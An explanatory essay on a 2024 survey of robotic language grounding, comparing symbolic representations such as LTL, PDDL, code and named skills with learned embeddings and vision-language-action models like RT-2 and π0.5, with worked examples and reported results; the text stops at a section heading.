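# Symbols versus learned embeddings in robotic language grounding: the 2024 survey by Cohen, Liu, Mooney, Tellex and Watkins

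## What is robotic language grounding, and what does the survey argue?

Robotic language grounding is the problem of connecting the words of a human instruction to the things a robot perceives and the actions it can take. Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Robots That Use Language* with the command "Pick up the cup." The robot must match the word "cup" to a particular pattern in its camera image. It must then produce a plan, or a policy (the rule, often a neural network, that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes), for moving its gripper into a stable grasp and lifting the cup. It should also meet requirements that the command doesn't state, such as not spilling the water if the cup has any in it.

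Engineers have two broad ways to turn a sentence into a robot's movement. They can define a formal representation, a language with exactly defined symbols such as a logic or program code, then translate the sentence into it and pass the result to a planner or controller. Or they can train a neural network on examples until it turns words and camera images into movement, using long lists of learned numbers instead of symbols. In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) arrange recent research between these two approaches and examine the drawbacks of each.

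### The symbol grounding problem

The word "grounding" goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens, combined by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes, that an observer can still interpret consistently as a whole. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other entries and never to a thing in the world.

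Harnad thought that attaching cameras and arms to the symbol system badly underestimated the difficulty, because picking out the objects that symbols refer to is most of the problem. He proposed starting from the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system needs something like a copy of the shapes they project onto the eye. To call both of them "horse", it needs a detector, usually a learned one, for the features that separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. The names of such categories then serve as elementary symbols, which can be combined into descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad suggested using a neural network to learn the detectors, so the idea of a hybrid between symbols and networks dates from when the problem was named.

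Roboticists use the term less strictly. Cohen and colleagues use "symbol grounding" to mean building a mapping from words or symbols to "sensorimotor substrates in the physical world". An engineer who connects a cup detector to the symbol `cup` has grounded the symbol by this definition, whether or not it means anything to the robot in Harnad's sense.

Large language models (LLMs) raise the same question in a new form, because they compute with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, called a vector, that is learned from data and represents a word, an image or a situation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how an LLM learns its embeddings. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and estimates the probability of every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's numbers to make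 the token that actually came next more likely. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. Vision-language models learn to predict whether an image and a caption belong together, which puts images and text in the same vector space.

The vector for "cup" is less arbitrary than the symbol `cup` in a program, since patterns of use have shaped it. Researchers disagree about what ties it to actual cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some LLMs can overcome the grounding problem, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, holds that LLMs still lack the direct sensorimotor connection between words and their referents. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that LLMs circumvent the problem by working on text that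 people have already grounded. The dispute settles little for someone building a robot, because even if a text-only model does refer to cups, the robot still has to find a particular cup on a table and close a gripper around it.

### Grounding graphs

Stefanie Tellex, one of the survey's five authors, came to robotics because she was dissatisfied with purely statistical language processing. The science writer Matthew Hutson recounts in *Hi, robot* that in college she wrote a program to answer questions such as "Who shot Lincoln?" from a block of text. She became disillusioned when she found that the method mostly counted which words appeared together. Deb Roy, with whom she worked for her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab, told her that perception and action were missing.

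Tellex's best-known early approach to grounding is Generalized Grounding Graphs, or G3, a 2011 model that she, Kollar and colleagues built for a robotic forklift and presented in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. The model builds a graph from the structure of each sentence and learns the meanings of words from data. A parser breaks a command into nested clauses and labels each one as an event, an object, a place or a path. Each clause gets its own part of a probabilistic graph, which links its words to candidate groundings, such as a pallet on the robot's map, a location or a sequence of movements. The shape of the graph depends on the grammar of the command. In "Put the pallet on the truck", "on the truck" gives a destination and attaches to "put", while in "Go to the pallet on the truck" it specifies which pallet.

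The system then searches for the set of groundings, Γ, that maximizes

p(Φ = true | command, Γ) = (1/Z) × Ψ₁ × Ψ₂ × … × Ψₙ

Here Φ = true means that every grounding fits its phrase, each Ψ scores the fit for one clause, and Z is a constant that makes the result a probability. Each Ψ is the exponential of a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. For example, one feature is true when the clause contains the word "on" and the second object supports the first. Training sets the weights, which gives the model a meaning for "on" that applies to any pair of objects.

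For training data, 45 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk watched videos of a simulated forklift and typed the commands they would have given an expert operator. The researchers held back some of these commands for testing, ran the model's plans in a simulator and asked other people to judge the resulting videos. The judges accepted 47% of the plans across the whole test set when the model used hand-annotated clause structures, and 54% of its thirty highest-confidence plans when the system parsed the sentences itself. They accepted 28% of the plans from a version with random scores and 91% of the original videos that the commands described.

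That is well above chance but far from dependable. Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, in *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models*, which explicitly presents G3 as an answer to Harnad, blame many of the errors on a shortage of data. One person called a pallet that stood apart from the others "the lonely pallet", and since "lonely" never occurred in training, the model had no meaning for it. Producing more such data took a lot of work, because people had to align each phrase with its grounding by hand. Other failures came from G3's design. It had no way to handle negation, so it could not understand "Don't pick up the pallet" however many examples it saw.

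### From the 2020 review to the 2024 survey

By 2020 there was enough work of this sort for Tellex to review it with Nakul Gopalan, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Cynthia Matuszek. Their review covers robots that follow commands, ask for help, describe events and hold a dialogue. It already places approaches on a spectrum, from word meanings that people define entirely by hand, through learned translation into a given formal language, to systems that learn new symbols and features from data. Tellex and colleagues discuss deep learning only briefly, and note that one common family of neural instruction-followers had been used on physical robots only where designers supplied a fixed set of symbols.

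The 2020 review predates the use of LLMs in robotics, so five researchers wrote a new survey, published in the survey track of IJCAI 2024, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Vanya Cohen and Raymond Mooney work at the University of Texas at Austin, Jason Xinyu Liu at Brown University, and David Watkins at The AI Institute, now the RAI Institute; Tellex listed both Brown and the institute as affiliations. The five contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order. They cover less than the 2020 review did, considering only how robots understand commands. They argue that LLMs have made it much easier to translate English into a formal language, so the open questions are now about the formal language itself. Researchers have to choose one, decide who or what supplies its symbols, and tie those symbols to real objects and movements.

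The survey sorts representations largely by whether they specify what must be true of the world (goal-based) or which actions to take (action-based). For the command "avoid the red room", Cohen and colleagues give the goal-based version as the formula ¬red_room, "not in the red room". (In a temporal logic it would need an "always" in front, or it would constrain only the first moment.) An action-based version might be "north, north, west, west, north, north". The formula applies in any building with a red room, while the list of moves works only for one floor plan and one starting point and doesn't record why the robot took that route.

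The survey goes from the most structured representations to the least. The table lists its six steps, with the advantages and disadvantages that Cohen and colleagues gave in their conference talk on 8 August 2024.

| Representation | What the instruction becomes | Advantages listed | Costs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, such as linear temporal logic (LTL) | A formula that the robot's behavior must satisfy | Unambiguous, verifiable, interpretable; smaller search | People must define the structure; low-level control is hard to express |
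| Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) | A planning problem with a starting state and a goal | Sound, complete and often optimal | People must define the structure |
| Code | A program that calls perception and control functions | Flexible; covers both the plan and low-level control | Needs ready-made perception and control for each domain |
| Predefined skills | A sequence of named behaviors, such as "pick up" | Adaptive | Needs the skills in advance; plans may be wrong |
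| Language and image subgoals | Sentences or generated pictures of intermediate steps | Adaptive | Needs the skills in advance; plans may be wrong |
| End-effector and joint-state goals | Numbers for the position of the gripper or the angles of the joints | Adaptive | Large training set and much computing; actions may be wrong |

"Sound" here means that any plan the planner returns will work in the world as the PDDL file describes it, and "complete" means that the planner will find a plan if one exists. A planner can be both even if the file describes the kitchen incorrectly.

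The order follows how much structure people build in beforehand. Logic comes first because its formulas describe the desired state of the world and leave another module to work out how to reach it. PDDL also states a goal, but it needs a full list of actions and their effects. Code can express either goals or actions. Predefined skills specify actions, so the LLM has to keep track of order, conditions and prohibitions.

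Cohen and colleagues concede that the boundaries are partly conventional. They write that many formal representations are Turing-complete (able to express any computation) and so can be translated into one another. This is true of Python but not of standard LTL. They are still right that an instruction can be much longer in one representation than in another. "Avoid the red room" is a short formula in LTL, but it may take a much longer program in Python unless someone has already written an `avoid` function.

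### What the authors conclude

The survey argues that symbols and learned embeddings involve a tradeoff. The built-in structure of symbols shrinks the learning problem, so a system may need less training data, and it gives engineers something exact to inspect and prove theorems about. It also limits the robot to meanings that the designers' language can express. Learned embeddings impose fewer constraints and can in principle represent more of what people say, but they need more data and computing, and they offer no comparable way to get explanations or formal guarantees (mathematical proofs that behavior meets a stated specification). The survey calls the two approaches complementary and recommends research that combines them.

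Cohen and colleagues also maintain that most existing systems are already mixtures. SayCan, for instance, chooses from a fixed list of skills, but neural networks estimate which skill is likely to succeed. The comparison table in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* supports this. It sorts 18 systems into eight formal, four intermediate and six end-to-end, where an end-to-end model is one trained network that goes from instruction and camera image to robot action. Two of the six, PaLM-E and VIMA, have "predefined skill" as their final output, the same entry as SayCan on the formal side. VIMA, a model for simulated tabletop tasks, is especially hard to place because its outputs are joint states or high-level actions with low-level parameters elsewhere in the survey, and gripper poses in the talk. A system's place on the spectrum is a good guide to how much its designers specified by hand,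 but not to what kind of output it has.

Cohen et al. also say that several prominent end-to-end systems owe part of their success to symbols, either predefined skills or movements divided into a fixed set of discrete values, and they would like other researchers to acknowledge this. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a symbol. Under Harnad's definition, symbols have to combine by rule and the whole system has to be open to a consistent interpretation, so an isolated token does not qualify. A named skill such as "pick up the sponge" comes fairly close to meeting this definition. A number for one of many small steps in the gripper's position is much further from meeting it, and a network that outputs such numbers gains none of the benefits that the survey attributes to logic.

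In an undated interview with the AI Institute, Tellex criticized the symbolic side of the field. She said that the usual route goes from language to a simplified abstraction and then to action, and that the abstraction, "the list of things a robot can do, is very limited". Better language models do not lengthen that list. At the institute, she planned to increase the number of things a robot can do from five or ten to a thousand by gathering a lot of data and making new capabilities easier to teach. The survey's conclusion also lists the lack of physical capability in existing robots as a limitation for every method on the spectrum. In the interview, Tellex blamed software more than hardware, because people can already steer robots by remote control through tasks that no algorithm could yet make them do alone.

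## How does a robot turn an instruction into a formal goal or plan?

In many recent systems at the formal end of the survey's spectrum, a language model translates the instruction and a planner or other conventional software does the rest. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, Lang2LTL, which translates navigation commands such as "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" into linear temporal logic (LTL). Liu and Tellex, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on Lang2LTL.

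### The command as a formula

An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of moments. Its smallest parts are propositions, which can change from true to false between one moment and the next. The proposition `walmart`, for instance, is true whenever the robot is at a particular Walmart. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with operators about time:

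- X p ("next"): p is true at the next moment.
- F p ("finally"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p ("globally"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before q first becomes true.

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p.

If the store on Main Street is a Walmart and the bank is a Chase, Lang2LTL translates the command as

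F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase)

`F walmart` requires the robot to reach the store at some point. `¬walmart U chase` requires it to reach the bank and to stay out of the store until then. The route street, chase, street, walmart satisfies the whole formula, but street, walmart, chase, walmart violates it because the robot enters the store before the bank.

That second route satisfies a different formula, F(chase ∧ F walmart), which only requires some visit to the store after a visit to the bank. Lang2LTL uses this pattern for commands such as "visit one place, followed by another". English speakers often don't make clear which of the two formulas they mean, but a translator has to choose one.

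By these definitions, the survey's formula for "avoid the red room", ¬red_room, needs a G in front. A robot that starts in the hallway and then drives into the red room satisfies ¬red_room but violates G ¬red_room. Lang2LTL uses the form with G for places that the robot must always avoid.

LTL is not Turing-complete. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the sequence one moment at a time, so LTL cannot count without limit. It can express "visit the bank at least three times", with a longer formula for each higher number. But it cannot express "never let your visits to the store outnumber your visits to the bank" for an unlimited number of visits. A Python program can check this with two counters, and it can also simulate any LTL automaton. Classical planning problems in PDDL have a similar limit to LTL because their set of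 possible states is finite.

### From the command to a moving robot

Lang2LTL produces its formula in four steps:

1. GPT-4, prompted with examples, picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system computes an embedding for each phrase and for each entry on its map, which lists names, addresses and types of business. It matches the phrase r to the entry z with the highest cosine similarity, (r · z) / (|r| |z|), which is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. This gives `walmart` and `chase`.
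3. It replaces the phrases with letters, giving "Go to A, but only after visiting B". T5-Base, a small language model that the researchers finetuned for the purpose, translates this into F A ∧ (¬A U B).
4. It puts the landmarks back into the formula and sends the result to a planner.

The model receives letters instead of place names, so it can apply what it learned in one place anywhere else. For example, it can translate a command about a shop that never appeared in its training data.

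The planner combines the map with the formula's automaton, which in this example tracks whether the robot has been to the bank. The planner therefore treats "on the street, bank not yet visited" and "on the street, bank visited" as different situations, and the robot may enter the store only from the second.

To train the translation model, Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 English commands with matching formulas, covering 15 kinds of task. Swapping the letters expanded this to 49,655 commands and 2,125 distinct formulas. For testing, they inserted OpenStreetMap landmarks from 21 cities into commands from the same collection, with 100 commands per city. The system recognized place phrases with 98.0% accuracy, matched them to landmarks with 98.2% accuracy, and got the complete formula right for 81.8% of commands.

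Lang2LTL transfers well to new places, but much less well to new kinds of command. On commands that other researchers had collected, its accuracy without further training dropped to 78.3% for a simulated indoor domain and 49.4% for a set of outdoor commands, where an earlier model had scored 45.9%. Accuracy also fell when whole formulas were left out of training, and fell further when whole types of formula were left out.

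The researchers also ran Lang2LTL on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor environments with eight landmarks each. Their appendix lists 58 commands, of which Lang2LTL translated 52 correctly. The robot carried out 40 of these, and the other 12 were impossible, such as "Go to the counter, but never visit the counter". The planner detected this and aborted. The six mistranslations show how narrow the learned patterns could be. The system handled "go to wooden bookshelf at least five times" but failed on "visit counter at least six times".

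Lang2LTL-2, a successor to Lang2LTL by Liu, Shah and colleagues, adds spatial relations and also uses vision-language models. It reached 93.5% accuracy on 21,780 commands in unseen city-scale environments, but this result is not directly comparable with Lang2LTL's because the datasets differ.

### Planning files, programs and named skills

PDDL divides a planning problem into two files. The domain file defines the predicates (symbols that are true or false of the world at a given moment) and the actions, each with its conditions and effects. To stack one block on another, for example, the robot must be holding the first block and the second must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the first block is on the second and the gripper is empty. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

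In *LLM+P*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), a human expert writes the domain file, and GPT-4 writes the problem file from an English description. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Without a worked example to follow, GPT-4 made up a predicate and left out the fact that one block was on the table, and LLM+P solved no problems in any of the seven domains tested. With an example, LLM+P solved 90% of the block-stacking problems, compared with 30% when GPT-4 wrote the plan itself.

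*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) has the language model write Python. The prompt contains a few commands with matching programs and lists the functions available for detecting objects and moving the robot. The model writes a program for a new command, and a Python interpreter runs it. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", the program moves the gripper to the can, closes it, reads its position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves the gripper to the new position and releases the can. The robot doesn't need a predefined skill for "move a bit to the right". If the program calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model to write it.

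Code can express almost anything, but in this setup no planner checks that the program follows the order the instructions require. When Lang2LTL's developers gave Code as Policies the 52 commands that Lang2LTL had translated correctly, it succeeded on 23. It failed on "visit brown wooden desk but only after bookshelf", which has the same structure as the store and bank example. The comparison somewhat favors Lang2LTL because it excludes the six commands Lang2LTL got wrong, and Code as Policies succeeded on two of those.

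Later systems add more checks on the generated code. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Code-BT, for example, which compiles programs into behavior trees (controllers that arrange actions and conditions in branches) and revises them using feedback during execution. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck, because code is discrete while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and the shape of its body.

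SayCan, which *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced, gives the language model less freedom, because of its fixed list of skills. At each step, the system scores every skill and runs the one with the highest score:

score = (how well the skill fits the instruction as the next step) × (its chance of success now)

The language model supplies the first number. The second comes from a value function, a network trained to estimate whether the skill will succeed from the robot's current situation. Suppose someone says "Clean the table with the sponge" while the sponge is on a counter across the room. These numbers are invented for illustration:

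| Skill | Fit with instruction | Chance of success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The robot goes to the counter. There, its chance of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.80, which would make that skill the best choice if its fit stayed at 0.60. A better language model improves the robot's choices without changing its skills. However, the rule cannot forbid an action. Given the command about the store and the bank, only the language model's probabilities would stop the robot from going to the store first.

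### How much easier have language models made translation?

Lang2LTL and LLM+P support the survey's claim that translation has become much easier. Lang2LTL works in a new city without retraining, and LLM+P needs only one example for each domain. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), a later study co-written by Tellex, reports less favorable results. It added one sentence to each of a set of standard planning problems, such as a rule that the robot must move the yellow block right after moving the red one.

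The experiments used four datasets built from two simple worlds. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in CoinCollector, an agent looks for a coin in a house. Models wrote either the plan itself or a formal description for a solver. The formal languages were PDDL, LTL, PDDL3 (a version of PDDL with a section for constraints), and code for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The table gives the percentage of CoinCollector problems that two of the models solved with and without the extra sentence.

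| What the model wrote | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan itself | 93 → 57 | 89 → 49 |
| PDDL | 90 → 52 | 65 → 26 |
| PDDL3 | 93 → 48 | 54 → 21 |
| SMT code | 75 → 40 | 45 → 23 |
| LTL | 97 → 36 | 100 → 44 |

The constraints "often" halve performance, as the body of the study says. The abstract's "consistently" is too strong, since Gemini-3-Flash fell only from 97% to 74% on BlocksWorld when it wrote the PDDL first and then edited it to add the constraint.

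LTL had the largest drops in the table, even though the prompt included patterns for "never enter this room" and "visit A before B", the two kinds of formula discussed above. The LTL test left out constraints on the starting state, so its figures are not fully comparable with the others. Huang and colleagues tested LTL only on CoinCollector, because LTL suits navigation better than problems with more complicated actions.

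Some of the errors were invalid syntax, which a solver reports and a model can often repair. The errors left after these repairs were mainly about meaning, such as a missing predicate or a wrongly encoded constraint. These are more dangerous on a robot because the planner may find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

PDDL3 has a special notation for constraints, but models did no better with it than with ordinary PDDL, and often did worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that PDDL3 is too rare in training data. *CaStL* (2024) also reports that language models have a low success rate with PDDL's constraint notation, and its system has the model write a Python script instead. The best formal language for a robot therefore depends partly on how much of it appears in a language model's training data.

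The study also weakens the original argument for LLM+P, that language models are bad at planning and should leave it to a planner. By 2025, Gemini-3-Flash solved 98% of the unconstrained BlocksWorld problems by writing plans itself and 97% by writing PDDL. Translating into PDDL still helped some models when the researchers replaced every name with a nonsense word. With these names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 24% of the problems directly and 78% through PDDL, which suggests that its direct plans relied partly on familiar wording. When the researchers also added constraints, it solved only 20% through PDDL.

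Cohen and colleagues are right that translation is much easier than it was before language models, but these results suggest that it still needed work, as did questions about the formal language itself. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less accuracy.

### Where the symbols come from

People chose the symbols in all these systems. They labeled the landmarks on Lang2LTL's map, wrote the predicates in LLM+P's domain file, named the functions that Code as Policies calls, and listed SayCan's skills. A robot that learned its own symbols would need less of this preparation.

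Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, derive symbols from the skills a robot already has. To plan with a skill, the robot needs to represent the set of states in which it can start the skill and the set of states it may end up in afterwards. A sequence of skills is sure to work if, before each skill, every state the robot might be in belongs to that skill's starting set. For "walk to the door" followed by "open the door", a useful symbol would be true whenever the robot is within reach of the handle. They prove that symbols for these sets are both necessary and sufficient for planning. Software can convert the result into PDDL, as they also show in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*.

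Such symbols are difficult to transfer to another environment. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2020) address this in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* by learning symbols from the agent's own point of view and then adding the details of each new task. The method still takes the skills as given, so it cannot give a robot new ones, which is the limitation Tellex complained about in the symbolic approach.

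Learned symbols also have no English names. In *Simultaneously Learning Transferable Symbols and Language Groundings from Perceptual Data*, Gopalan, Rosen and colleagues (2020) learn symbols from demonstrations and then learn to map language to them. After a few demonstrations, their mobile robot could follow commands such as "Take left at the end of the hallway" in places it had never been.

Even with the right symbols, a robot may not be able to tell which object a person means. If a map has two Starbucks, Lang2LTL picks one at random. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, handle this kind of ambiguity with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is uncertain. Their robot searches for an object that a person has described, pointed at, or both. It keeps a probability for each place where the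 target might be, and updates it after every observation:

new probability ∝ old probability × V^a × G^b × L^c

V, G and L measure how well the camera image, the gesture and the words fit that location, and the exponents a, b and c set how much weight each one gets. As an invented example, suppose there are three red cups, each with probability one third. The words "the red cup" fit all three equally, so they don't change the probabilities. If the gesture scores for the cups are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and b is 1, the probabilities become about 73%, 18% and 9%. The planner can then decide whether to move, look again or declare that it has found the target.

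In simulation, the system found the target in 89% of trials with both language and gesture, 71% with language alone, 62% with gesture alone and 48% with neither. Wrong information was much worse than none, because misleading cues shift probability onto the wrong object. Success fell to 9% with a wrong description and to 2% when the words and the gesture conflicted.

The evidence from a physical robot is thinner, because He and colleagues showed Spot completing a search but did not report a success rate. They also measured how quickly the uncertainty fell while the robot stayed in place, in a scene with three identical red cups and two other objects. Ten observations reduced the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by 61% with both cues and by 34% with language alone. People still defined the robot's actions and supplied the map of obstacles, while learned models interpreted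 the images, gestures and words.

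## How do learned embeddings produce movement, and do they generalize better?

At the learned-embedding end of the spectrum, a network turns an instruction and a camera image directly into numbers that move the robot's arm. The best-known early example is RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that Google announced in July 2023. A VLA is an end-to-end model built on a pretrained vision and language model and trained to output robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 robotics' "GPT-3 moment".

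### From words to arm movements in RT-2

Suppose someone tells the robot to throw away the trash. RT-2 then repeats the following steps:

1. It splits the instruction into tokens and the camera image into patches, and represents each one as an embedding.
2. It predicts the next token, as a language model does, except that the tokens it can choose from now stand for movements.
3. It outputs eight integers. One indicates whether to stop. The other seven say how far to move and rotate the gripper and how wide to open it.
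4. Conventional software converts the integers into a target position for the gripper, works out the joint angles that will put it there, and moves the arm.
5. The camera takes a new image.

*RT-2* (2023) describes how the integers work. The researchers divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins, so that bin k, counting from zero, stands for roughly

low + (k + ½) × (high − low) / 256

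If the gripper could move between −10 and +10 cm along one axis (a range invented for illustration), each of the 256 bins would be about 0.8 mm wide. Bin 128 would leave the gripper almost still, and bin 241 would move it 8.9 cm. For the version of RT-2 built on the language model PaLM-E, the researchers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. When the robot is acting, the software lets the model output only these 256 tokens.

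Writing movements as tokens let the researchers train one network on web data and robot data together. Google's *Speaking robot* explains that RT-2 had already learned something about trash from the web, including that a bag of chips becomes trash once someone has eaten the chips. In more than 6,000 trials, RT-2 matched its predecessor, RT-1, on familiar tasks and succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for RT-1. But *RT-2* acknowledges that the web data taught the robot no new motions. The robot could use movements it had already learned on new objects, so Tellex's complaint about the short list of things a robot can do still applies.

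### Continuous actions and pictures of subgoals

Many later VLAs output continuous numbers instead of bins. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a movement. Others predict the numbers directly. These models usually produce a chunk of consecutive actions at once.

*A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* reports that the systems it covers run their control loops at 1 to 3 steps per second, which Cohen and colleagues consider too slow for someone who says "move to the left" and then "okay, stop". That figure fits the largest version of RT-2, but π0 can send up to 50 commands per second. At that rate, a network that outputs actions in chunks of 50 only has to run once a second. If the robot carries out the whole chunk before it checks for new input, it may take a second to respond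 to "stop". The survey's figure is out of date for movement, but the concern about interruptions still applies to robots that work this way.

Another group of methods generates a picture from the instruction and uses it to guide the movement. In a system by Black and colleagues that the survey covers, an image-editing model takes the current camera image and generates an image of how the scene should look a little later in the task. A second network moves the arm to make the scene match, and the process repeats. A picture can show details that the instruction leaves out. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of "put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes. The image model has to guess the location, though, and Cohen and colleagues note that learning to generate images takes more data.

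Some newer systems learn from video but don't generate it while the robot acts. Le Fil Robotique's *TAPESTRY* (2026) describes one that starts from a pretrained video generator and treats each moment of an action as one more patch of video. Part of its training data is video of people and robots with no recorded actions, which is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations.

### Is an action bin a symbol?

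Cohen and colleagues think that several end-to-end systems, including RT-1, RT-2 and VIMA, owe part of their success to symbols. This is most convincing for VIMA. Its designers made moving an object from one place to another a single unit of behavior, so the network didn't have to learn this.

RT-2's bins are harder to classify. The tokens are arbitrary and every complete string can be interpreted as a movement, but each token marks a position on a scale. Bin 129 means slightly more of the same quantity than bin 128, whereas `walmart` and `chase` have no such order. A digital photograph also typically stores each color value as one of 256 levels. If rounding to 256 levels were enough to make something symbolic, the camera image would be symbolic too, and the survey's spectrum would lose its non-symbolic end. The closest thing to a real symbol in RT-2's output is the integer for stopping,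 which has no neighboring values and means that the task is over.

Bins can still be useful. They let a language model control a robot with the same next-token prediction it uses for text, and they can represent two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, without averaging them into a path that hits the obstacle. Flow matching can also represent both options, so bins are not essential. π0.5 uses both methods, with discrete action tokens in its first stage of training and continuous actions later. Cohen and colleagues may therefore be right that discretization helps, but as a way to encode numbers for training.

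π0.5 provides better evidence for their broader point that end-to-end systems contain symbols. Before it moves, it generates a short subtask in English, such as an instruction to pick up a particular object.

### The argument about data

The survey argues for symbols partly because they let a robot recombine what it already has, as Lang2LTL does, and use existing mapping and motion-planning software. An end-to-end model has to learn all of this from examples. Cohen and colleagues expect that, with enough examples, such a model could generalize as flexibly as a language model does with text.

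They compare this tradeoff to a result by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan from 2001, about two ways to classify things. To sort email, for instance, naive Bayes learns how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. It then scores a message by multiplying these probabilities together:

score(spam) = p(spam) × p(word₁ | spam) × … × p(wordₙ | spam)

Naive Bayes treats the words as independent of one another within each class, which they are not. Logistic regression doesn't make this assumption and learns the weight for each word that best separates the two classes. Ng and Jordan showed that the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its best performance grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. Given enough data, though, logistic regression does at least as well, and usually better,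 because it doesn't rely on the false assumption.

In the analogy, a formal language corresponds to the independence assumption, which helps when data are scarce and gets in the way when they are plentiful. Cohen and colleagues also attribute the advantage to "more parameters", but Ng and Jordan's two classifiers draw the same kind of boundary, and logistic regression has no more parameters than naive Bayes, so the difference comes from the assumption. The analogy also doesn't show how much data a robot would need before the end-to-end model overtakes the symbolic one.

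Cohen and colleagues expect that point to come eventually, citing Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder thinks this is already happening in robotics, through large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning (practice guided by rewards) in simulation.

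Cohen and colleagues are more cautious, because the argument depends on a growing supply of data and they do not know where it will come from. Language models could learn from text on the web. The largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*), and nobody has a comparable stock of recorded robot movements. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the shortfall a "100,000-year data gap" (Design World, 2025).

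### What happens in unfamiliar situations?

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms. Performance improved as the company added training homes, and with about 100 homes the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test environment. This supports the survey's prediction, at least for ordinary household chores.

π0.5 scored lower on other tests. *ARC*, an anonymous and undated study, ran it on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark that the model had not trained on, and it succeeded in 28.0% of trials. The researchers then labeled existing demonstrations with short explanations of why each action was appropriate and what it should accomplish. Finetuning the model on these raised its success rate to 45.3%. On a set of real-robot tasks, the rate rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. Both increases suggest that π0.5 could already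 make many of the movements it needed but had trouble choosing between them.

A common way to test whether a VLA follows its instruction is to change the wording. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus adds 10,030 variants that change the camera position, starting pose, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise or phrasing. In its tests, some VLAs' success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further tests showed that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A robot that recognizes the task from the scene can pass a paraphrase test without using the instruction, so a better test is to keep the scene the same and change the requested task.

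Changing the task partway through causes a related problem. Le Fil Robotique's *Causeway* (2026) reports that VLAs often fail at a task they have learned if they have just finished another one, because the first task leaves the robot in a position from which it never learned to start the second. A symbolic planner can handle this if it has an action that returns the robot to a suitable starting position.

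Some apparent failures to follow instructions occur because the instruction leaves out necessary information. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, trained π0.5 to sort instruments into containers, with a colored ring in the image marking the right one. Without the ring, the model chose the wrong container in five of ten trials, as expected from guessing, because the instruction referred only to the "highlighted" container. Another version, which received "left" or "right" in the text and no ring, chose correctly in all ten.

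### Adding a symbolic plan to a VLA

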